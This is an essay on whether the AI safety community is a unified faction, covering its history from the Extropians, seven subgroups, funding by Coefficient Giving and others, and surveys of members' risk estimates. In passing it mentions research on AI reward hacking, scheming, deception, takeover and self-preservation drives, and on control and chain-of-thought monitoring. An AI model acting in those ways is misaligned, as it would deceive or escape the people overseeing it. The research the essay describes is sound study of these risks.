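# Is the AI safety community a unified faction or a set of groups with conflicting strategies?

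## What is the AI safety community, and what would make it a faction?

The AI safety community is the network of researchers, funders, campaigners, company staff and officials who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It grew out of an internet mailing list in the 1990s and now has members in the leading AI companies, universities and several governments. Its members argue in public over whether AI development should slow down and whether people who fear the technology should help build it, though outsiders often treat them as a single body with a single programme. A faction is a group that shares aims and acts together to achieve them, so a shared worry is not enough to make the community a faction.

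Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. One expected route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable ones with little human work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future.

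In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) summarise the usual argument that machines pose such a risk. As systems grow more capable, they will pursue longer-term goals without supervision. Training may give them goals that their designers did not intend, and researchers have already seen small cases of this. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather them even if that harmed people. Other members worry less about rogue machines than about people using AI for terrorism, cyberattacks or war.

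Three terms describe possible responses to the risks of AI. A pause is a halt to training more capable models, for a fixed time or until set conditions are met. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and change its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Under restricted access, the developer keeps the weights private and decides who may use or inspect the model, and for what purpose.

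### Origins

The mailing list belonged to the Extropians, libertarians and transhumanists who hoped technology would lift the biological limits on human life. Its members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. According to *A double feature on the Extropians*, much of today's argument about AI and existential risk was already there in 1996. But the Extropians looked forward to the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and transforms the world. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the list from September 1998, asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater.

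In about 1998, Yudkowsky made "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" the foundation of his ethics, in a passage quoted in Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*. He recalls in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that he then thought a superintelligence would be moral. If so, delay would only mean more deaths. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity. In July 2000 he and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was one of the field's first organisations. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, its mission on its tax forms was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, though its successors in the field fear self-improving AI.

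Yudkowsky's doubts developed in stages. In 2001, his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* treated benevolence as something a designer would have to put into the machine. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates his full reversal to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 designs and concluded that they would have been lethal. "I knew I had to stop," he wrote. He was especially critical of an argument he had once used himself, that a project which delays to work on safety will lose to rivals who do not care about it. He now thought that being the best available project was no protection if it still wasn't good enough.

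Legg disagreed in a comment under the essay. He argued that making an AI friendly would probably take longer than making the first powerful one, so anyone who insisted on making AI friendly first was unlikely to win the race. The two men agreed that friendliness mattered but drew opposite plans from it. Safety-minded people now have much the same disagreement about Anthropic.

Yudkowsky also had ties to the people building AI. Justen writes that at a party after the 2010 Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who within weeks gave DeepMind its first major investment. Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI five years later, partly because they did not trust Hassabis with what he might build.

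By then the worry had two homes. LessWrong, a discussion site that grew from Yudkowsky's blog posts on clear thinking, took superintelligence seriously long before most people did. The other was effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning. It started with global poverty. Over time its leading thinkers gave more weight to people not yet born, and since extinction would prevent all of those lives, preventing extinction moved up their list. They did not all come round quickly. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a cutting critique of the Singularity Institute. In 2016 that foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, made AI risk an official focus, and it became the field's main donor. (It also funds Justen's employer, as Justen discloses.)

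The same year, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the field closer to ordinary computer science. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits it with turning the philosophers' concerns into five research problems, including reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way nobody wanted, and scalable oversight, where people must supervise systems that outperform them. A researcher could work on any of the five without holding a view on whether AI might cause human extinction.

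The wider public joined the debate after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that this was not enough and that AI development should be shut down entirely. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, then published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. The statement included no policy proposals, which is presumably why people building the systems could sign it.

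Governments followed in November 2023, when 28 countries signed a declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. Campaign groups such as PauseAI, which wants development halted, began holding street protests. The community's concerns multiplied as its membership grew, and by Justen's account they now range from engineered pandemics to job loss and child safety. In *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), the news outlet Transformer faults the older, technical core for sounding the alarm before it had built a coalition with broad appeal.

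### Where the field ends

With so many newcomers, it is no longer obvious who belongs, and the word "safety" does not settle the question because people use it differently. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American policy texts. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) is mostly about AI in normal use, and its idea of safety includes discrimination and bias. California's bill SB 1047 (2024) is about models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea that different groups can work on together because they don't have to agree on exactly what it means.

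Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the groups should agree on the simplest definition available, which they call the Safety Conception. It says that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. A study of racial bias in face recognition is then AI safety in the same sense as a study of rogue superintelligence. They expect many safety researchers would accept this if asked.

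Those researchers' behaviour counts against this broader definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction between a manifest concept, which people think they are applying, and an operative concept, which governs how they actually use a word. They argue that many in the field work with a narrower concept in practice. Alignment researchers discuss their work on a website whose stated reason for existing is the danger that powerful, misaligned AIs pose to civilisation. A 2024 paper co-written by several prominent scientists describes "the AI safety problem" as a threat to humanity's survival or its control over its future. This narrower concept leaves bias, privacy and misinformation at the margin. A different narrow concept treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies and manages hazards in engineered systems. It excludes Bostrom's theoretical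 work on superintelligence and proposals to license large models, since neither uses an engineer's methods.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject the objection that the simple definition is too wide to mean anything. They argue that it excludes plenty of work on AI, such as research on whether an AI system's power over people is legitimate, on justice for those it has already harmed, or on how it could help people flourish.

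They argue that a definition of AI safety should explain why the field's central projects belong together and should help reduce harm. Their point about explanation is strong. Methods for looking inside a model, or for making it resist attack, apply to present systems as much as to future ones. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both are in the training text. A definition that covers only catastrophe would count only part of this work as AI safety.

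The argument from harm reduction proves less than it seems to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imagined research communities, and the one with a wide remit could hardly lose, because they stipulate that it ranks projects solely by how much harm each can be expected to prevent. They consider the worry that catastrophic risks would get less attention in this community, and reply that such risks would lose only their automatic priority and would still come first if they deserved to, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that they don't. But a real field with a wide remit might not rank projects so well. It might drift towards whatever is easiest to measure, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that work on existing systems is much easier to assess.

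They conclude that the Safety Conception is the best one, and so they propose a field that does not yet exist, with shared conferences, no separate "ethics" and "safety" teams inside companies, and funders who will pay for work that doesn't mention catastrophe.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead defines AI safety as covering only unintended harm, in settings where nobody is attacking the system. A terrorist's misuse of a model would presumably count as a security problem. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) separates the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, much as people can all value justice and still disagree about what it requires, so a person can reject the Extropians' picture of the future and still want AI to be safe.

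### What the definition does to the answer

The community looks united if it is defined narrowly. Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into "one coherent" epistemic community, a network held together by shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They treat AI ethics, the study of AI's present harms, as a parallel community. Their evidence comes from web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Some of these are places where committed members gather, so some coherence is to be expected there.

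The AI safety community is no longer unified if it includes ethics researchers, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini would have it. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) still saw a divide between safety and ethics, although some thought the two shared the same goals and differed only in their methods.

Another problem with the narrow definition is that it requires members to believe in catastrophic risk, so their agreement on this is not a finding. They can still disagree about how likely catastrophe is, how soon it could happen, and what to do about it.

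A workable middle course is to define the community as the people and organisations that say they are trying to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. This definition includes both a specialist in biological weapons who finds talk of extinction far-fetched and a campaigner who wants all frontier training to end. Its boundary is still blurred, but it excludes most research on bias in hiring software, without implying that such research matters less.

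The field's unclear boundaries also make its size hard to estimate. About 1,100 people worked in it full time in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 2025 total did technical research, and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. These are rough estimates of the staff at some 115 organisations. They omit some Chinese institutes, as well as university researchers who do safety work under another name. They also include 15 people at the AI Now Institute, which Justen places in the ethics camp.

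Research output suggests a much larger fringe. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of those accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, based on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Yet only 150 of 954 safety papers checked for 2026 had a visible tie to a known safety organisation or funder. Many of these researchers may have little to do with LessWrong or effective altruism, so findings about the 1,100 may not apply to them.

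### Four tests of unity

The first test is shared belief about the danger: whether members agree on roughly how likely a catastrophe is, roughly when it would happen and what would cause it. The second is shared institutions, meaning common funders, forums, employers and training programmes. A community could pass both tests and still not be a faction. Economists, for example, read the same journals and train in the same departments, but often take opposite sides in budget debates.

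The third test, shared policy aims, is harder to pass. Members would have to want the same things from companies and governments on three unavoidable questions: how fast development should go, whether developers should release model weights, and who should have access to the most capable models. People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about what to do, as Yudkowsky and Legg had found by 2008.

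The last is joint action, though a single alliance is weak evidence of a faction. Steve Bannon, the populist Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator, are not a faction, yet in July 2025 both opposed a plan to penalise American states that regulate AI. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. Better evidence would be organisations that back the same bills and candidates year after year, pool their money to do it, and compromise on their own goals to keep the alliance together.

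## Which groups make up the community, and what ties them together?

In early 2026, the organisers of a private summit for leaders in AI safety surveyed their guests and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. A reader objected that the guests mostly shared an "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" outlook, and guessed that this outlook accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. EA is effective altruism, and Constellation and Trajan House are offices in Berkeley and Oxford where many effective altruists have worked. Another commenter named five groups that the label leaves out: the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the pause campaigners, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of AI risk, and Anthropic. An organiser accepted that the guest list was selective.

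The commenter's list is useful because insiders drew it up while arguing about who was missing, but it needs two changes. Anthropic belongs in a wider group of company staff, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind also employ safety researchers. The list also omits the government institutes, which hardly existed before late 2023. These changes bring the total to seven groups.

### Seven groups and their bets

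The circle around MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, is the oldest of the groups. In 2013 MIRI turned from public outreach to mathematics, and its researchers tried to work out how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions, a subject called agent foundations. They worked on the assumption that nobody could make a superintelligence safe without first understanding what it would be, and they gave practical use a much lower priority. According to *What just happened?*, an essay on the field's history, Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, explained in 2015 that the work addressed the parts of the problem that would stay unsolved even if the problem were much easier. In 2024, with those parts still unsolved, MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy. The circle also includes much of LessWrong and Oliver Habryka, who runs the site.

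The effective altruist network is larger and much richer. It centres on Coefficient Giving and includes career advisers, training programmes and non-profit research groups that work on existing models. Redwood Research develops "AI control", a set of checks intended to stop a model from doing serious damage even if it tries to. METR measures what frontier models can do, and Apollo Research looks for signs that they deceive people. People in this network tend to justify a project by its expected effect on the chance of catastrophe. *What just happened?* contrasts this with MIRI's attitude and argues that the habit has made people in the field less rational.

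Safety staff inside AI companies can work on models that outsiders cannot yet use. They have also had the most commercial success, though perhaps not of the sort they wanted, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others developed it in 2017 as safety research, and it is now a standard step in making a commercial chatbot. The number of papers published each year on it and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and most of that work no longer counts as safety research.

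Company teams also depend on their employers. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after the two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Leike, left. The commenter put Anthropic's people in a separate group because they are more comfortable with racing rivals than the effective altruists, but the commenter doubted that they have a coherent worldview of their own.

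Academic researchers mostly treat safety as a set of computer-science problems. Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley in 2016, with early funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). In 2025 Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build a "Scientist AI" that would have no agency of its own and could monitor systems that do. Most of the newer academics have no visible link to these organisations, and some would dislike the association. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by a researcher in the field, quotes a colleague who said they do alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

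The people who study power and institutions are harder to define as a group, and the commenter, who claimed to be one of them, admitted that the group "isn't very well-defined right now". They worry less about one machine seizing control than about many AI systems, and the companies and governments that own them, becoming more powerful than everyone else. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports that most of the researchers interviewed described an AI takeover, while a minority described extreme inequality, failing institutions, and people gradually losing influence without any single moment of defeat. If the minority are right, a model that obeys its owner perfectly might still be part of the problem. New organisations have begun to specialise in these risks. Softmax studies alignment among many interacting agents, and Formation Research works on the danger that a bad regime becomes permanent.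 The summit's guests also wanted more work on such risks.

Campaigners for a pause rely on public pressure. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, spoke at a protest called Stop the AI Race in 2026. ControlAI, a group that wants binding law on superintelligence, lobbies politicians directly. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) explains that ControlAI begins by getting attention, through advertisements to the public and cold emails to politicians, and then tells people plainly about the danger. Some people had recommended that it talk about current issues instead. By Alfour's count, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 of them backed its campaign.

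The last group is the government institutes, which Britain and the United States set up first and Canada and Australia have since copied. They mainly test AI models. In April 2026 the British institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. The institutes' staff answer to political leaders, whose priorities change. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

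Justen divides the field differently, treating AI safety as a single tribe, meaning people who share basic assumptions about AI, feel some comradeship, and have events, forums or funders in common. The tribe has two lineages, one from Yudkowsky and one from Open Philanthropy, with "open wounds" between them. Justen doesn't count academics as a tribe, on the grounds that they lack a shared ideology about AI's future. This classification began as a talk for journalists who needed to tell safety people from accelerationists and AI ethicists, and the differences within AI safety look small in that comparison.

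A chronology of the field from 2005 to mid-2026 records 323 events, such as grants, papers and the founding of organisations. Its compiler drew lines between some 115 organisations and 17 directions of work, but the resulting diagram was unreadable. Philosophy and strategy made up 67% of events in 2005-2013 and 6% in 2024-2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. In the latest period, researchers account for 29% of events, companies for 26% and governments for 24%. These percentages cover only the events the compiler managed to collect, and recent years got more thorough treatment, so the exact figures don't mean much. But the broad shift from a few philosophers to many specialists is hard to doubt. The chronology lists 24 new organisations in 2024 alone.

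The seven groups are the most useful division for a question about strategy, because each has a different idea of what would prevent disaster. But their membership overlaps. Christiano, for example, has belonged to four of the seven by affiliation. He wrote prolifically on LessWrong, did safety research at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and is now head of safety at the American government's institute.

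### The case for a single community

A 2024 study by Ahmed and her colleagues opens with an imagined computer-science student who wants to learn about the ethics of technology and joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The student finds online forums about the future of AI, decides to work on reducing its risks, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the forums. Eventually the student notices that one community has shaped all these decisions and is also shaping what governments and newspapers think about AI.

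The study looks at four places where this happens. Career advisers and web forums bring people in and give them a common vocabulary. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive create urgency. Research papers turn the worry into technical problems, and prize competitions pay newcomers to work on them. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other, because people who join for moral reasons produce the findings that persuade the next people to join. They therefore see one epistemic community where others might see a number of friendly groups. Its members work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas spread well beyond the forums.

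Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that as a graduate student at Berkeley she kept meeting a tightly clustered set of people at AI events. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, started giving large sums to their causes through his FTX Future Fund, and she began the project to see how the money would affect them. The fund collapsed with his company that November, but the community kept growing.

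The loop that the study describes is real, and anyone who has read the forums will recognise it, but the study can't show how much the people in the loop agree. By design, it doesn't examine parallel communities in depth, so it has no comparison group to show whether AI safety is more coherent than, say, AI ethics or climate science. It also doesn't count opinions, and none of the four sites would show what members want a government to do. People who share a forum's jargon and heroes can still argue about everything, as they often do on LessWrong.

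Ahmed told Hendrix that some of the professors who took FTX money treated it as just another grant and never looked into the ideas behind it. She had also met people in effective altruist merchandise who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. These people were inside the network without sharing all of its beliefs. She also said that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. If that was common, more projects have such links than is publicly visible.

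The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on ideology and power in AI. The issue's co-editor, Jenna Burrell, described her circle to Hendrix as roughly the AI ethics community. She said the contributors reviewed one another's papers, partly because such work was hard to publish elsewhere. A critic could call this insular, but it doesn't make the findings wrong. Still, the claim of coherence comes from a rival community, so it needs support from evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a forum. Funding is the most obvious source of such evidence.

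### Who pays

Coefficient Giving dominates the field's funding. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient has been looking for other donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* puts those donors' contributions at over $200 million in 2025, across all its causes.

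The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, gives estimates for the rest of the field. These are its larger entries.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | AI safety broadly, among about a dozen causes |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Advises large donors and runs its own funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250m | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, AI's effects on the young |
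| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Mostly existential risk from AI |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20m | Quarterly grant rounds, using the Survival and Flourishing Fund's selection process |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Academic research |

By these figures, Coefficient supplied about three quarters of the money in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026, even though its spending will more than double. The estimates are rough and, according to the bulletin, may count some sums twice. Longview's 2025 figure may also be too high for AI alone, because *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal to its donors, gives a figure of over $50 million that year for all its work, including its work on nuclear weapons.

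The chronology's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 looks out of date for 2026. The grants and programmes it lists for eight public bodies, from Britain's institute to the American military's research agency, add up to about $339 million over several years. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Committed money has not yet been spent, and a list of grants may miss what governments pay their own staff, but the balance has clearly moved toward philanthropy.

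Sums like these let a small number of people decide which parts of the field grow. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, which had received about $25 million from Coefficient in 2021-2023. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million towards an institute that would bring leading mathematicians into safety work within 12 days of the first conversation. It also sees helping to create organisations that it thinks should exist but don't as part of its job.

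Funders have decent reasons to hurry. Coefficient thinks that transformative AI could be only a few years away, and that organisations need time to hire before more donors arrive. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* makes a similar case for small, quick grants to new projects, while acknowledging that most will yield little. But moving fast is risky when so much depends on one funder's judgement. If its grantmakers are wrong about which research is promising, many organisations will make the same mistake, and they may not find out quickly.

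### Training, offices and Anthropic

The same money pays for much of the training. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, has seen applications rise about twentyfold in three years and is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a tight circle of donors close to effective altruism funds both MATS and ARENA, another course. Graduates go on to varied jobs, but one of the summit's guests said that most of the fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies. The guest thought this was fine but wanted the field to do more. It is more awkward for pause campaigners, because their allies are helping to train staff for the companies the campaigners want to stop.

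The community is also concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where its members often share offices. Transformer suggests that few safety researchers in the Bay Area lack close friends or partners in their own office or at a frontier company. Its main example is METR, which exists to evaluate the companies' models. Yet METR's founder and several of its researchers came from those companies, and others came from Coefficient, Longview and the careers service 80,000 Hours. METR began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Christiano, now a government official, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient.

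The closest ties are between Coefficient and Anthropic, and Justen describes three. Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure at Open Philanthropy until 2024, married Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, the sister of its chief executive, and joined the company in January 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until he resigned in 2024. He still makes grants, since Coefficient names him as one of the two people who recommended the money for Epoch AI. Moskovitz and Tuna were major early investors in Anthropic in 2021. In early 2025, they reportedly moved their stake, worth more than $500 million when Justen wrote, into a non-profit separate from Open Philanthropy.

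These ties probably affect some people's judgement, because it is hard to think badly of a company that your friends run. Justen finds that people near Open Philanthropy are more likely to see Anthropic as the cautious company that might save the day, while those near Yudkowsky are more likely to call it a hypocrite. But the beliefs may have come before the ties, since someone who already thought that a careful company at the frontier would make the world safer had a good reason to invest in one, join its board or work there.

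The conflict of interest exists regardless. A funder that pays for independent evaluators and has personal links to one of the companies they evaluate ought to expect questions, even if everyone behaves well. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these tensions in good faith. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, so it has its own interest here. It still published the details, which is slight evidence that the funding doesn't prevent critical coverage.

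### What the field gained and lost by leaving academia

Transformer's larger complaint is that the field has cut itself off. The separation began partly because universities weren't interested. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics considered people who worried about existential risk "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares the suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Most university departments also couldn't afford to train frontier models. So people who took the risk seriously found their own donors and published on their own websites.

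Safety researchers gained speed by giving up peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. On LessWrong, or on its more selective offshoot the AI Alignment Forum, an author can get detailed criticism within days. Working at a non-profit also frees researchers from company vetting. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that communications, policy and legal staff there combed through research papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect those staff to approve. Peer review also has problems of its own, as some overworked reviewers in computer science now hand the job to ChatGPT.

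Familiarity also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said he has to vet a stranger but can just message somebody he knows. That makes sense for each person hiring, but it puts outsiders at a disadvantage across the field. The Alignment Forum also makes entry harder for outsiders. Even people who do alignment research for a living have to earn the trust of existing members to join, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. In 2023 Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to.

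Some researchers say the community's insularity weakens its work. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts do, keep rediscovering existing methods. A more serious criticism concerns studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. One group of researchers compares these studies to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, whose authors read too much into the animals' signs. They argue that most of the scheming papers come from a small set of overlapping authors in a close-knit community that has argued that superintelligence could arrive soon, and that this leaves the work open to bias and groupthink. They want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

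Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has blamed the fashion for mechanistic interpretability on Anthropic's leadership and "associated grantmakers". The grantmakers' role looks doubtful. The chronology includes only about $1 million in grants earmarked for interpretability, while papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. That grant figure is too low because it wouldn't include general grants and training stipends. Even so, students choose topics for many reasons, one of which, Saphra and a co-author suggested in 2024, was free pizza, and a company with well-known researchers and interesting results can start a fashion without paying for it.

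*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses the danger of a monoculture, in which a close-knit field relies on trust and reputation and stops noticing its own mistakes. It proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to share their materials and disclose attempts to break their own results. Outsiders could then check a claim without knowing anyone involved. The code would help with weak evidence but would have less effect on the choice of topics, which depends on what funders and mentors find interesting.

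The charge of ideological sameness is also partly out of date. *Studying People to Study AI* reports that the field has responded to it by taking in technical work on governance and the study of whole systems rather than single models. Most safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences now have no visible tie to the field's known organisations or funders. The description of the field as an intellectual island fits the forums and non-profits much better than the thousands of academics who now publish on safety. But the newcomers have done little to close the older gap with AI ethics. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that safety and ethics researchers connect mostly with their own side, and that the links between the two groups are fragile.

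### What a common funder can and can't do

The MIRI circle, the effective altruist network and many company staff clearly share institutions. They read the same forums, and many of them took the same courses or received money from the same few donors. Academic researchers and government officials share these institutions only in part, and their numbers are growing.

Shared institutions don't imply a shared strategy here, because the funders don't agree on one to impose on their grantees. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to restrict AI with speed limits, off-switches and committees that can veto dangerous projects. Schmidt Sciences funds safety research alongside work to make AI more capable. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose models worry many others in the community. An organisation might take money from all three and have to satisfy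 donors with quite different aims.

Donors, including Moskovitz, also fund people who disagree with them. In 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a fund he set up with initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. The commenter on the leaders' survey had named Habryka and Yudkowsky among the biggest critics of the consensus view.

A large funder does have power over the balance between strategies. Coefficient expects to give more than thirty times as much in 2026 as Tallinn's fund. If one approach can hire a hundred people and another three, then after a few years the better-funded one will look like the view of the field and newcomers will meet it first, even if nobody has changed their mind. The forums have the opposite effect, since people can write a well-argued post without funding. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe, is among the most upvoted posts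 on LessWrong.

The groups can still work together on a narrow point. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the British government's institute signed a paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They wanted developers to preserve the ability to read this reasoning, which future training methods could easily destroy. People from rival companies could sign the paper because it included no call for any of them to build more slowly.

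## What do surveys show that its members agree and disagree about?

Members can share funders and forums and still disagree about how dangerous AI is. In February, the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security asked their guests how likely "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was. The 59 published answers had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

Nobody answered below 5%, so they all took the danger seriously, but their answers varied widely. The middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and the highest was 95%. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, but nine guests put the chance at 70% or more. Someone at 5% expects humanity to come through and has reason to weigh the downsides of each precaution, which matter much less to someone at 95%.

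Some of the spread comes from the question's wording. It doesn't mention AI, and one guest was thinking mostly of indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Guests also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another did not count as disempowerment any future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed.

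The guests agreed more about timing. The organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median guest gave AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2033. Half of the guests chose a year between 2031 and 2036, and nobody chose one after 2045. Guests who expected AGI sooner tended to see more danger, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). These dates also don't show how unsure each person is. In early 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving before 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195.

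### How members differ from other AI researchers

AI researchers in general give much lower odds of catastrophe. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a study by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Some of the forecasts they collected have already proved much too slow. They asked three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The version closest to the summit's covered the next 100 years, and the median answer was 5%. People who think the risk is negligible rarely choose careers in preventing it, so it is unsurprising that the summit's median is five times as high.

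Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction, and 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. They disagreed about the pace of AI progress. About 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster progress would, and 27% preferred the current speed.

To find out where safety researchers disagree with other people in AI, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people in AI how much they agreed with nine statements. P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and AGI here means AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. These are the average answers to six of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

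| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
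| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

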